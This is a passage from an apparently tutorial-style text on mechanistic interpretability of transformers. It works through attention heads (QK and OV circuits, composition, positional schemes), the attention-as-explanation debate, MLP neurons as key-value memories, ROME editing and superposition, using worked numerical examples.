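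Thrash and colleagues measured an example of the unpredictability he describes. They changed the stream of Llama 3.2 by equal amounts in different directions, and the output probabilities moved much more for some directions than for others. To estimate beforehand which directions would matter, they had to calculate how sensitive the output was to each one through all the later layers.

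## Causal attention, split into where to look and what to copy

Attention layers move information between token positions, and each layer divides this work among its heads. A head's computation separates into two parts, which determine how much it takes from each visible position and what it copies from there.

### One head, step by step

Suppose each word in "Dogs often chase cats" is one token and the stream has only three coordinates, which mark verbs, nouns and plurals. "Dogs" and "cats" start out as (0, 1, 1), "often" as (0, 0, 0) and "chase" as (1, 0, 0). Real streams aren't laid out this neatly, but the arithmetic is the same. The head in this example finds the subject of a verb and records at the verb whether that subject is plural.

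Write $x_i$ for the normalized stream at position $i$ (the example skips normalization). The head multiplies it by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

Each query, key and value has 64 entries in GPT-2 small but only one in the example, where $W_Q = (1, 0, 0)$, $W_K = (0, 4, 0)$ and $W_V = (0, 0, 1)$. The query at "chase" is therefore 1, the four keys are 4, 0, 0 and 4, and the four values are 1, 0, 0 and 1.

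The score between a destination position $i$ and a source position $j$ is the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$, divided by the square root of the head size $d_h$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The divisor is 8 in GPT-2 small and 1 in the example. Vaswani and colleagues introduced it because dot products grow with the number of entries. If the entries of a query and a key were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, a dot product over 64 of them would have variance 64, so its typical size would be 8. They suspected that scores this large push softmax into a region where the gradients are tiny and training stalls.

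Next comes the causal mask, which sets the score to minus infinity wherever the source comes after the destination. At "chase" this removes "cats". The three visible positions have scores of 4, 0 and 0, and softmax turns these into

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + 2} \approx 0.965, \qquad \frac{1}{e^4 + 2} \approx 0.018, \qquad \frac{1}{e^4 + 2} \approx 0.018$$

These weights are one row of the head's attention pattern $A$. Without the mask, "cats" would also score 4, and the two nouns would each get a weight of 0.49.

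The head then averages the values with these weights, which gives 0.965 × 1 + 0.018 × 0 + 0.018 × 0 = 0.965. A fourth matrix, $W_O$, expands the result to the width of the stream. Here it is a single column, (0, 0, 1), so the head adds (0, 0, 0.965) at "chase". The verb's vector now carries a mark that its subject is plural. For any head, the whole calculation is

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

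The same matrices apply at every position, including those where the head has nothing useful to do. At "often" the query is 0, so both visible positions score 0 and get a weight of one half, and the head marks the adverb as half plural. The head can't give every position zero weight, because softmax weights always sum to one. Trained heads often avoid this problem by putting the unneeded weight on an attention sink, which is a token, such as the first, with a small value vector.

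A token's share of the attention also depends on the other tokens' scores and how many there are. A token that scores 4 higher than each of the others gets 96.5% of the attention when there are two others, but only about 5% when there are 999. A head therefore has to give a token a much larger lead to single it out in a long text.

GPT-2 also adds a learned constant, or bias, to each query, key and value. The key and value biases have very little effect on what the head does. The key bias shifts all of a destination's scores by the same amount, which cancels in the softmax. The value bias passes through the weighted average unchanged because the weights sum to one, so the head adds the same vector at every position. Only the query bias affects the attention pattern, because it raises the scores of some source tokens for every destination.

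### Why heads add up

Code for transformers usually describes the heads of a layer as a joint operation. It stacks the twelve 64-entry results into one vector of 768 entries and multiplies that by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this equals a sum over separate heads. Cut the large matrix into twelve blocks of 64 columns, one for each head, and

$$\begin{pmatrix} W_O^1 & \cdots & W_O^{12} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} r^1 \\ \vdots \\ r^{12} \end{pmatrix} = W_O^1 r^1 + \cdots + W_O^{12} r^{12}$$

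where $r^h$ is the result of head $h$. This is the rule that a matrix times a vector adds up scaled columns, applied to one block of columns at a time.

Each attention output in the running sum therefore splits into twelve vectors, one per head. Apart from the output biases of the attention layers, the final stream of GPT-2 small is a sum of 158 vectors (two from the embeddings, 144 from heads and twelve from MLP layers). Direct logit attribution can score each head separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that the method can also divide a head's contribution among the source positions $j$, because the head's output is a sum over $j$.

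Heads in the same layer don't receive each other's output, but they can still share a task, because training adjusts them together and nothing in the loss discourages sharing. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the attention matrices of a small model into learned subcomponents without regard to the boundaries between heads. The subcomponents it finds in the value matrix are not confined to particular heads, so one kind of information may travel through several heads at once. A single head may therefore not be a meaningful unit to interpret, even though it is a distinct part of the computation.

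### The QK and OV matrices

Queries, keys and values are intermediate results, and one can eliminate them. Substituting their definitions into the score gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

and moving $W_O$ inside the sum gives

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

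Elhage and colleagues call the two halves the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what the head adds to the destination per unit of attention to a source. In the example, $W_{QK}$ is a 3 × 3 matrix whose only nonzero entry is a 4 in the row for verbs and the column for nouns. $W_{OV}$ has a single 1, in the row and column for plurals. So the head selects its source by whether it is a noun and copies whether it is plural.

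The products $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are better to study than the four original matrices, which training determines only up to an arbitrary choice. If we multiply $W_K$ by any invertible 64 × 64 matrix and $W_Q$ by the transpose of that matrix's inverse, the queries and keys change but every score stays the same. A single coordinate of a query is therefore as arbitrary as a single coordinate of the residual stream. The same is true of values. $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ don't change under these substitutions.

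In GPT-2 small, both are 768 × 768 matrices with 589,824 entries, but their rank (the number of independent directions in a matrix's output) is at most 64, because each passes its input through a vector with 64 entries. The head therefore copies from at most 64 directions of the source's stream and adds to at most 64 directions of the destination's. Any component of the source along the other 704 directions has no effect on what the head copies. Similarly, the QK circuit matches at most 64 directions of the destination's stream against at most 64 of the source's.

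The QK circuit is easier to inspect directly than the OV circuit. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) argues that the QK half is already legible because anyone can plot an attention pattern, whereas the OV half is opaque because the values are dense vectors whose coordinates may not correspond to anything we can name. The paper is right about the OV half but overstates how legible the QK half is. A plot shows where a head attended on one text but not why. The weight of 0.965 on "Dogs" could come from a head that attends to nouns, to subjects, or to the first word.

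Several groups have tried to recover the reason by splitting the query-key interaction into features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) reviews this work. In one case, researchers trained probes for the width of a text line and the number of characters, and showed that these two features interact in the attention scores. Most of these methods require learning features first, with a probe or a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-expresses activations as a few active features out of many). The paper's own method doesn't require this training.

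### Freezing the pattern

An attention head is a nonlinear function of the residual stream, partly because of the softmax. Removing the softmax, as linear-attention designs do, would still leave the head nonlinear, because it computes both the scores and the values from the stream and then multiplies them together.

All of a head's nonlinearity is in its attention pattern. Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment that runs the model twice, recording every head's attention pattern on the first run and forcing each head to reuse it on the second, whatever its queries and keys are. On the second run, the weights $A_{ij}$ are constants, so $\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV} x_j$ is linear in the stream. If the model has only attention layers and its normalization scales are also held fixed, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens.

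The frozen model gives the right output for the original text but may be wrong for any other. For example, if the vector for "Dogs" is halved to (0, 0.5, 0.5), a frozen pattern also halves the head's output at "chase", from 0.965 to 0.482. In the real head, the score also drops from 4 to 2, so the weight falls to 0.787 and the output to 0.393. Freezing the pattern lets us divide a head's output among the tokens it attended to, but it leaves out any effect a token has by changing the attention weights.

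### Path expansion in one layer

With the pattern held fixed, one can multiply out a whole attention-only model. Write the embedding of the $j$-th token as $W_E t_j$, where $t_j$ is the vector with a single 1 that picks out the token. Leave out position, biases and normalization. After one attention layer, the logits at position $i$ are

$$W_U\Big(W_E t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij} W^h_{OV} W_E t_j\Big) = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij} \big(W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\big) t_j$$

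Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion. The left side is a product with one factor for each stage of the model, and the right side is a sum with one term for each route from an input token to the logits. The first term is the direct path, which can only supply bigram statistics. Every other term corresponds to a path through exactly one head.

The matrix $W_U W^h_{OV} W_E$ has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row "Obama" and column "Barack" is the amount the head adds to the logit of "Obama" per unit of attention to "Barack". A second matrix of the same size, $W_E^\top W^h_{QK} W_E$, determines the attention pattern, because the score between two tokens is $t_i^\top (W_E^\top W^h_{QK} W_E)\, t_j$, divided by $\sqrt{d_h}$. Both matrices are computed from the model's parameters alone, and together they describe everything a head can do in this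 model. The destination token affects a head's output only through the attention weights, so if two different tokens give the same attention weight to "Barack", the head copies the same information from "Barack" to each of them.

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, shows how much can depend on adding the heads' outputs. The model reads three names, such as "John Mary Mary", and must give the one that occurs only once. A one-layer model with a single head gave each of the two names a probability of about one half. With two heads of half the size, and so the same number of parameters, the model solved the task perfectly. The first head's output lay closest to the sum of the two names' directions, $c + w$ for the correct and the wrong name, and the second head's output lay closest to the difference, $c - w$, though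 it also had a component along the sum. Adding the two outputs reinforces the correct name and roughly cancels the wrong one. The experiment used only six names, and every training batch contained all 60 possible sequences, so it shows what two added heads can represent but does not test the model on new inputs.

### Composition in two layers

In a second layer the heads receive the embeddings plus whatever the first layer has added. Take one head in each layer. Write $e_i$ for the embedding at position $i$ and $o_i$ for the first head's output there. The second head's score, before the division, is

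$$(e_i + o_i)^\top W_{QK} (e_j + o_j) = e_i^\top W_{QK} e_j + \underbrace{o_i^\top W_{QK} e_j}_{\text{query}} + \underbrace{e_i^\top W_{QK} o_j}_{\text{key}} + \underbrace{o_i^\top W_{QK} o_j}_{\text{both}}$$

A one-layer model has only the first term. In query composition (Q-composition), the first head's output at the destination affects what the second head searches for. In key composition (K-composition), the first head's output at a source affects which searches that source matches. Suppose the first head has marked "chase" as having a plural subject. If a second head at "chase" uses that mark to search for other plural words, it relies on query composition. If a head at a later word searches for verbs with plural subjects and finds "chase", it relies on key composition.

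Value composition (V-composition) concerns what the second head copies. If a head at "cats" attends to "chase" and copies the plural mark, then information from "Dogs" has reached "cats" in two steps. Let $B$ be the first head's pattern and $A$ the second's. Substituting $o_j = \sum_k B_{jk} W^{(1)}_{OV} e_k$ into the second head's output gives the extra term

$$\sum_k (AB)_{ik}\; W^{(2)}_{OV} W^{(1)}_{OV}\; e_k$$

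This has the form of a single head, with pattern $AB$ and OV matrix $W^{(2)}_{OV} W^{(1)}_{OV}$. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. If "cats" gives "chase" a weight of 0.9, this route gives "Dogs" a weight of 0.9 × 0.965 ≈ 0.87. Two heads that each attend to the previous token form a virtual head that attends two tokens back. Query and key composition can't be reduced this way, because their terms are inside the softmax.

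Virtual heads can far outnumber real ones, since GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, before counting longer chains. When Elhage and colleagues froze all the attention patterns in a two-layer attention-only model and cut the paths that run through two heads in succession, the effect on the loss was small, though they expect virtual heads to matter more in larger models. Adhikari's two-layer model, with one head in each layer, also composes mainly through queries and keys. Induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, need this kind of composition. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) distinguishes a version that uses key composition from one that uses query composition.

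To find pairs of heads that might compose, Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrices that would have to interact and measure the size of the product. For key composition the score is

$$\frac{\lVert W^{(2)}_{QK} W^{(1)}_{OV} \rVert_F}{\lVert W^{(2)}_{QK} \rVert_F \, \lVert W^{(1)}_{OV} \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high when the second head's keys depend on the directions that the first head writes to. They subtract the value expected for random matrices, since two unrelated heads also overlap a little. Their first published diagram of these scores was wrong. A bug in their software had computed a different quantity, and the corrected diagram shows more composition than they had reported. Like virtual weights between MLP layers, the score describes only a possible connection.

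GPT-2 also has MLP layers between its attention layers. The expansion still holds for the paths that bypass them, but a path through an MLP layer can't be written as a product of fixed matrices.

### Where position comes in

Of the parts described so far, only the mask, which hides later positions, can help a head distinguish one "dog" from another "dog" three words earlier. When Adhikari trained the two-head model without position embeddings, its accuracy fell from 100% to about 70%.

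With GPT-2's position vectors $p_i$ in the stream, a first-layer score has four parts, just as it does with composition:

$$(e_i + p_i)^\top W_{QK} (e_j + p_j) = e_i^\top W_{QK} e_j + e_i^\top W_{QK} p_j + p_i^\top W_{QK} e_j + p_i^\top W_{QK} p_j$$

The last part depends only on the positions of the tokens. For GPT-2 it is a fixed table with 1,024 rows and columns, and a head in which this part dominates will attend by position, for example always to the previous token. Vaswani and colleagues built their vectors for absolute positions from sine and cosine waves because a shift by a fixed number of tokens, such as "one back", is then the same linear map everywhere in a text, and a matrix such as $W_{QK}$ can contain that map. They also tried learned vectors and got nearly identical results.

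Position vectors of this kind stay in the residual stream, so heads can copy them and later layers can use them. Rotary position embeddings instead rotate the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ by angles proportional to $i$ and $j$, respectively, just before the dot product. The rotations are the same in every head, according to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026).

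The method treats the entries of a query or key as pairs and turns each pair in its own plane, at its own speed. Let $R_i$ be the matrix that carries out all the turns for position $i$. Turning back by $i$ steps and forward by $j$ steps amounts to turning by $j - i$ steps, so $R_i^\top R_j = R_{j-i}$. As *AdaRoPE* (2026) sets out, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(R_i q_i)^\top (R_j k_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \frac{x_i^\top \big(W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K\big) x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

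The absolute positions cancel, so the head has a different QK matrix for each distance instead of a single one. Suppose a query and a key are both (1, 0) before rotation and are rotated by 60 degrees per token. Their dot product is 1 at distance zero, 0.5 at distance one, −0.5 at two and −1 at three, and it returns to 1 at distance six.

With the usual settings, pair $f$ (counting from zero) turns by $10{,}000^{-2f/d_h}$ radians per token. In a head of size 64, the fastest pair completes a circle in about six tokens and the slowest in about 47,000. The slow pairs turn very little over a paragraph, so they can match content almost regardless of distance, while the fast pairs can distinguish neighbouring tokens. Some models leave part of each query and key unrotated, and *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this part as matching meaning independently of position.

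Rotary embeddings make weights easier to read in one way, because the stream contains no position vectors to disentangle from the words. But describing a head now takes a separate table of token-to-token scores for every distance. The freedom to replace $W_Q$ and $W_K$ with equivalent matrices also mostly disappears, because each pair of coordinates has a fixed place and rotation speed. Rotary embeddings don't change the OV matrix. *RoVE* (2026) makes this contrast explicit and proposes rotating the values too, so that what a head copies would also depend on distance.

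### Heads that share keys and values

GPT-2 gives every head its own keys and values. Most current large models don't, according to *HydraHead* (2026), because doing so slows down text generation. A program that generates text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens and has to load them from memory for every new token. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) proposed grouped-query attention, in which each group of query heads shares one set of keys and values. With as many groups as heads, this is ordinary attention, and with a single group it is an older design called multi-query attention.

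"GQA: Training Generalized Multi-Query Transformer Models from Multi-Head Checkpoints" converted a large T5 model, an encoder-decoder, by averaging the key and value matrices within each group of heads and training the model for another 5% of the original steps. With eight groups, the time per sample fell from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, and the average score on summarization, translation and question answering fell from 47.2 to 47.1. A single group was only slightly faster, at 0.24 seconds, and scored 46.6.

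The algebra carries over with a change of labels. If head $h$ belongs to group $g$, then

$$W^h_{QK} = (W^h_Q)^\top W^g_K, \qquad W^h_{OV} = W^h_O W^g_V$$

Each head keeps its own query and output matrices, so it has its own attention pattern and its own effect on the stream. The heads' outputs still add up, as the equations in *TransMLA* (2025) show. But all the heads in a group copy from the same few directions of the source. If GPT-2 small had four groups, the twelve heads of a layer could copy from at most 4 × 64 = 256 of the stream's 768 dimensions, whereas they can now cover all 768. Some similarity between heads in a group therefore comes from the design and is not evidence that they learned related jobs. An experiment that changes one key or value vector alters every head in its group.

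### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Researchers were plotting attention weights long before this algebra, and they treated the heavily weighted words as the reasons for a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation* on text classification, question answering and inference between sentences. Their main models were recurrent networks that process text word by word in both directions, with a single attention layer on top.

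Jain and Wallace first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in output from deleting the word. The rank correlation between attention and the gradient averaged 0.37 on film reviews, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. They then looked for different attention weights that gave the same output. For one negative review, the model had put much of its attention on "waste". When they moved the weight to other words, including "was", the prediction stayed at 0.01. They argued that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction.

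Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but not the second experiment, because Jain and Wallace had overwritten the attention weights by hand, one text at a time, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that attention could be one valid explanation among several: "Existence does not Entail Exclusivity". On two news datasets, a model with uniform attention did almost as well as the original (F1 score of 0.960 against 0.964 on one of them), so those datasets couldn't settle whether attention explains a model's predictions.

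In their most informative test, they used the recurrent model's attention weights to weight the words in a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On the task of detecting diabetes from hospital discharge notes, this network had an F1 score of 0.404 with uniform weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the recurrent model's weights. Weights from a model they had trained to attend differently while making similar predictions scored only 0.503. On the anemia task, though, these alternative weights did as well as the originals. So trained attention usually carries information about which words matter, but other attention patterns can work too.

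The equations for a head explain both results. With 1,000 visible positions, a head in GPT-2 small has 1,000 attention weights, but its result has only 64 entries. Keeping those entries and the sum of the weights fixed imposes 65 linear conditions, which leaves at least 935 independent ways to shift the weights slightly without changing the result. If the same holds for Jain and Wallace's models, they were bound to find alternatives, especially since a two-way classifier outputs even fewer numbers. But the QK circuit produces one pattern, and it may be impossible to produce the others by changing the text or the model's parameters.

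The algebra also gives the correct way to use a weight. In a one-layer attention-only model, the amount that source $j$ adds to the logit of token $b$ through a head is

$$A_{ij}\; \big(u_b \cdot W_{OV}\, x_j\big)$$

with the normalization scale held fixed. The attention weight is one factor of two. If the value vector at "Dogs" had a length of 0.1 and the one at "often" a length of 10, then "often" would contribute the longer vector, 0.18 against 0.10, with less than a fiftieth of the attention. Ferrando and colleagues review measures that correct for this by multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector, or of that vector after $W_O$. They report that methods of this family, which combine the corrected weights across layers, agree well with models' behaviour on classification benchmarks, though critics find the usual way of combining layers too simple.

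Correcting for length doesn't solve the other problem, which is that $x_j$ can hold information about more than the word at position $j$. Elhage and colleagues argue that attention patterns are straightforward to interpret when heads act alone, but that each kind of composition makes the simple reading unreliable in a different way. After value composition, attention to "chase" may carry information about "Dogs". After query or key composition, words that a head doesn't attend to may still determine where it attends. Jain and Wallace's data fit this account. When they replaced the recurrent network with an encoder that processes each word separately, so that no position could hold information about its neighbours, attention's correlation with the gradient rose to about 0.65 on both the film reviews and the newsgroup posts.

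Others have asked whether the question is worth pursuing. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone who wants to know which input words matter should use saliency methods, which are designed for that purpose. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, considered only tasks where attention correlates with importance, and still concluded from experiments with people that it fails as an explanation. They tested whether attention maps improve users' trust and reliance, not whether the maps are faithful to the model. A survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), describes the dispute as unlikely to end soon.

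For mechanistic work, it is enough to know that an attention weight is exactly how much of a source's value vector enters a head's result. To learn what that vector contains and how its weight was determined, a researcher has to trace the earlier layers, where most of GPT-2's parameters are in the MLPs.

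## MLP layers as sums of neurons

At each position, an MLP layer multiplies the normalized stream $x$ by a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, which gives one number per neuron, and adds a bias to each. Then it applies a nonlinear function $f$ to every number separately and multiplies the results by a second matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$. Write $k_n$ for row $n$ of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $v_n$ for column $n$ of $W_{\text{out}}$. Since a matrix times a vector is a sum of scaled columns, the layer adds

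$$m = \sum_n f(k_n \cdot x + b_n)\, v_n + c$$

to the stream, where $c$ is a constant. The number $f(k_n \cdot x + b_n)$ is the activation of neuron $n$, and $v_n$ is its output vector. The simplest common choice for $f$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoothed version that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs.

The formula is exact, so each MLP layer's term in the residual stream sum can be split into one term per neuron. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, so counting each one separately makes its final residual stream a sum of 37,010 vectors, plus biases. Direct logit attribution then gives neuron $n$ a score equal to its activation times $u_b \cdot v_n$. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt.

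### Neurons as keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, compared this sum to an older device called a neural memory. A neural memory stores pairs of vectors, each made up of a key and a value. It takes the dot product of an input with every key, turns the results into weights with softmax and returns the weighted average of the values. An MLP layer does almost the same, with $k_n$ as the keys and $v_n$ as the values. The difference is that $f$ doesn't normalize, so the weights needn't sum to one. (These keys and values are fixed parameters, whereas an attention head computes its keys and values afresh for each text.)

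Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key in the memory matches a pattern in the preceding text and that its value favours the tokens likely to follow. To test this, they took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and picked ten neurons at random from each layer. For each of the 160 neurons, they found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25.

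The students found at least one pattern for every neuron they examined, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the sentence beginnings fitted some pattern. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns mostly concerned wording, such as ending in "substitutes". In later layers they more often concerned meaning, such as television shows or a time range. But a pattern had to appear in only three of 25 sentence beginnings, which is a low threshold, and an average of 3.6 patterns may mean that many neurons responded to several different things. The students also saw only the sentence beginnings that activated each neuron most strongly, which show a tiny part of its behaviour.

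The evidence about values was weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each $v_n$ by the unembedding matrix and checked whether the top token matched the actual next token in the neuron's most activating text. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. The match rate then rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most neurons still had no match.

Two years later, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, asked the looser question of whether the tokens that an output vector favours have anything in common. Graduate students examined the top 30 tokens for each of 120 output vectors from GPT-2. One vector favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", but also "burgers" and "sushi". The students matched 37% of the tokens to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors.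 In the Wikipedia model the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. So output vectors carry recognizable concepts, although people also matched tokens from random vectors to concepts nearly half as often as those from GPT-2's.

This study also supports looking at neurons separately. When the students examined the output of a whole GPT-2 layer, they could match only 11.8% of the top tokens to a concept, excluding punctuation and very common words.

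### The whole activation as one key

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) read the same formula differently in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They treat the full list of neuron activations, $h = f(W_{\text{in}}x + b)$, as a single key, and $W_{\text{out}}h$ as its value. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) compare the two readings in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*. A layer has one key per neuron in the first reading but infinitely many in the second, because every possible combination of activations is a key.

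The choice matters when researchers try to change what a model says about a fact. Suppose a prompt gives the key $k_*$ and an editor wants the layer to output $v_*$. ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, replaces $W_{\text{out}}$ with

$$W_{\text{out}} + (v_* - W_{\text{out}} k_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1} k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1} k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ records which activations tend to occur together in ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes in proportion to $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$, so keys that resemble $k_*$ are affected too.

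Suppose a layer has two neurons with output vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and $C$ is the identity matrix. The key (1, 1) gives the output (1, 1), and we want (3, 1). The edit changes the output vectors to (2, 0) and (1, 1), which add up to (3, 1). But a prompt that activates only the first neuron now gives (2, 0) instead of (1, 0). Changing one "fact" in this reading changes the output vector of every neuron that was active, which also changes what those neurons contribute on other prompts.

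The denominator can also cause problems. When Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica, the denominator and the size of the update were both about a thousand times outside their usual range. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fifty-fold.

Some evidence suggests that individual neurons are too small a unit of analysis. In the Wikipedia model, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active on a typical text. In at least 68% of cases, the top token for the whole layer was not the top token for any single neuron.

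Neither reading shows that MLP layers store facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains that ROME starts from the observation that any linear map can serve as an associative memory from keys to values. The second reading therefore fits every matrix, so it can't be evidence about what a particular matrix has learned. To get that evidence, researchers need interventions that locate where a model's answer comes from.

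### Where path expansion stops

An attention-only model with frozen attention patterns can be multiplied out into separate paths because every step is linear. An MLP layer can't be expanded this way because its activation function $f$ is nonlinear. Suppose the first coordinate of the stream is 1 when the previous token was "New", the second is 1 when the current token is "York", and each is 0 otherwise. A neuron with input weights (1, 1) and a bias of −1.5 then passes 0.5 to $f$ when both conditions hold, −0.5 when only one does, and −1.5 when neither does.

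| "New" | "York" | Input to $f$ | ReLU activation | GELU activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.100 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.154 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.154 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.346 |

With ReLU, the neuron is active only for "New York". No linear map can do this, because its output for (1, 1) must be the sum of its outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is 0. Adding a constant doesn't help, since the formula $0.5x + 0.5y - 0.5$ fits the last three rows but gives −0.5 instead of 0 in the first.

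Any division of the 0.5 activation between "New" and "York" is a convention, because neither produces any activation alone. In an attention-only model with frozen attention patterns, by contrast, each path has a definite share of the output.

Freezing helps to a limited extent here, as it does for attention. While the ReLU neuron is active, its output is $x + y - 1.5$, so "New" and "York" each contribute 1 and the bias subtracts 1.5. This formula is correct for the prompt with both words, but if we remove "New", it predicts −0.5, while the real neuron outputs 0.

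MLP layers are also harder to analyze than attention because no single matrix from tokens to logits describes the layer on all prompts. An attention head applies the same OV matrix to whatever it attends to, so researchers can study that matrix without running the model. In an MLP layer with ReLU neurons, freezing which neurons are active gives a different matrix for each combination, and 3,072 neurons allow up to $2^{3072}$ combinations.

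### Why neurons are special directions

The nonlinearity that blocks path expansion also makes the neurons a privileged basis, which gives researchers a place to start interpreting the layer. Suppose two neurons have inputs (1, −1). ReLU turns these into (1, 0). If we rotate the inputs by a quarter turn to (1, 1), apply ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, −1) instead. The rotation changes the layer's output, so the choice of basis matters for the neurons, unlike for the coordinates of the residual stream.

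Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a privileged basis gives features an incentive to line up with neurons but doesn't force them to. The basis only makes it sensible to ask whether a neuron means something.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the incentive has a large effect. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers" and measured the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms. Then they looked for the smallest set of units that preserved this difference when every other unit of the same kind was held at its average. They needed about a hundredth as many units when they used neuron activations as when they used coordinates of the MLP output, which has no privileged basis. With a better method of choosing neurons, they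 needed about 200 of the model's more than 450,000.

Some of the neurons found in other tasks had a clear role. On questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas, increasing or decreasing a single neuron's activation could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 examples. But finding a small circuit for one task doesn't show that its neurons are used only for that task, and the 200 neurons for verb agreement may all have other functions on other texts.

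### Unrelated triggers and superposition

Researchers often find polysemantic neurons, which respond to things with no obvious connection. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples from ResNet50, an image classifier. One neuron responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, another to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. Elhage and colleagues say that neurons with a single clean meaning seem to be rare in language models.

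Superposition is one proposed explanation for why a single neuron responds to several features. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. If a model tolerates a little interference between features, it can therefore represent far more features than it has neurons. Most features then can't have their own neuron, so each neuron has to respond to several.

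*Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrates this in a small network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU. Some features counted more in the loss than others. When all five were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

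Some arithmetic shows why rarity matters. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with a value of 1, the dot products with the five directions are

$$1, \quad 0.31, \quad -0.81, \quad -0.81, \quad 0.31$$

ReLU removes the negative values, and a bias of −0.31 removes the two small positive ones, so only the right feature is left. Now suppose the first and third features are both present. The dot products become

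$$0.19, \quad 0.62, \quad 0.19, \quad -0.5, \quad -0.5$$

and the strongest signal belongs to the second feature, which is absent. If the features occur independently, two or more of them are present together 26% of the time at 80% sparsity, and only 8% of the time at 90%. Storing five features pays off once such collisions are rare enough.

The pentagon also shows how a polysemantic neuron could arise. If the first direction lies along the horizontal axis, a neuron aligned with that axis responds to the first feature at full strength and to two others at about a third of that strength. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that polysemanticity may be a tradeoff for representing more features rather than a failure of training.

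### How far the toy model carries

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy network. They knew the toy network's features in advance because they had put them there. Nobody has a list of the features in GPT-2, so nobody can compare the number of features with the number of neurons. The definition of a feature that the researchers had in mind adds to the difficulty, as they partly admit. They take a feature to be a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron. By that standard, a polysemantic neuron almost automatically counts as a sign that the network is too small.

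*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes the toy model as designed to encourage superposition. The model still shows that superposition can happen, but it is limited evidence of how often it happens elsewhere.

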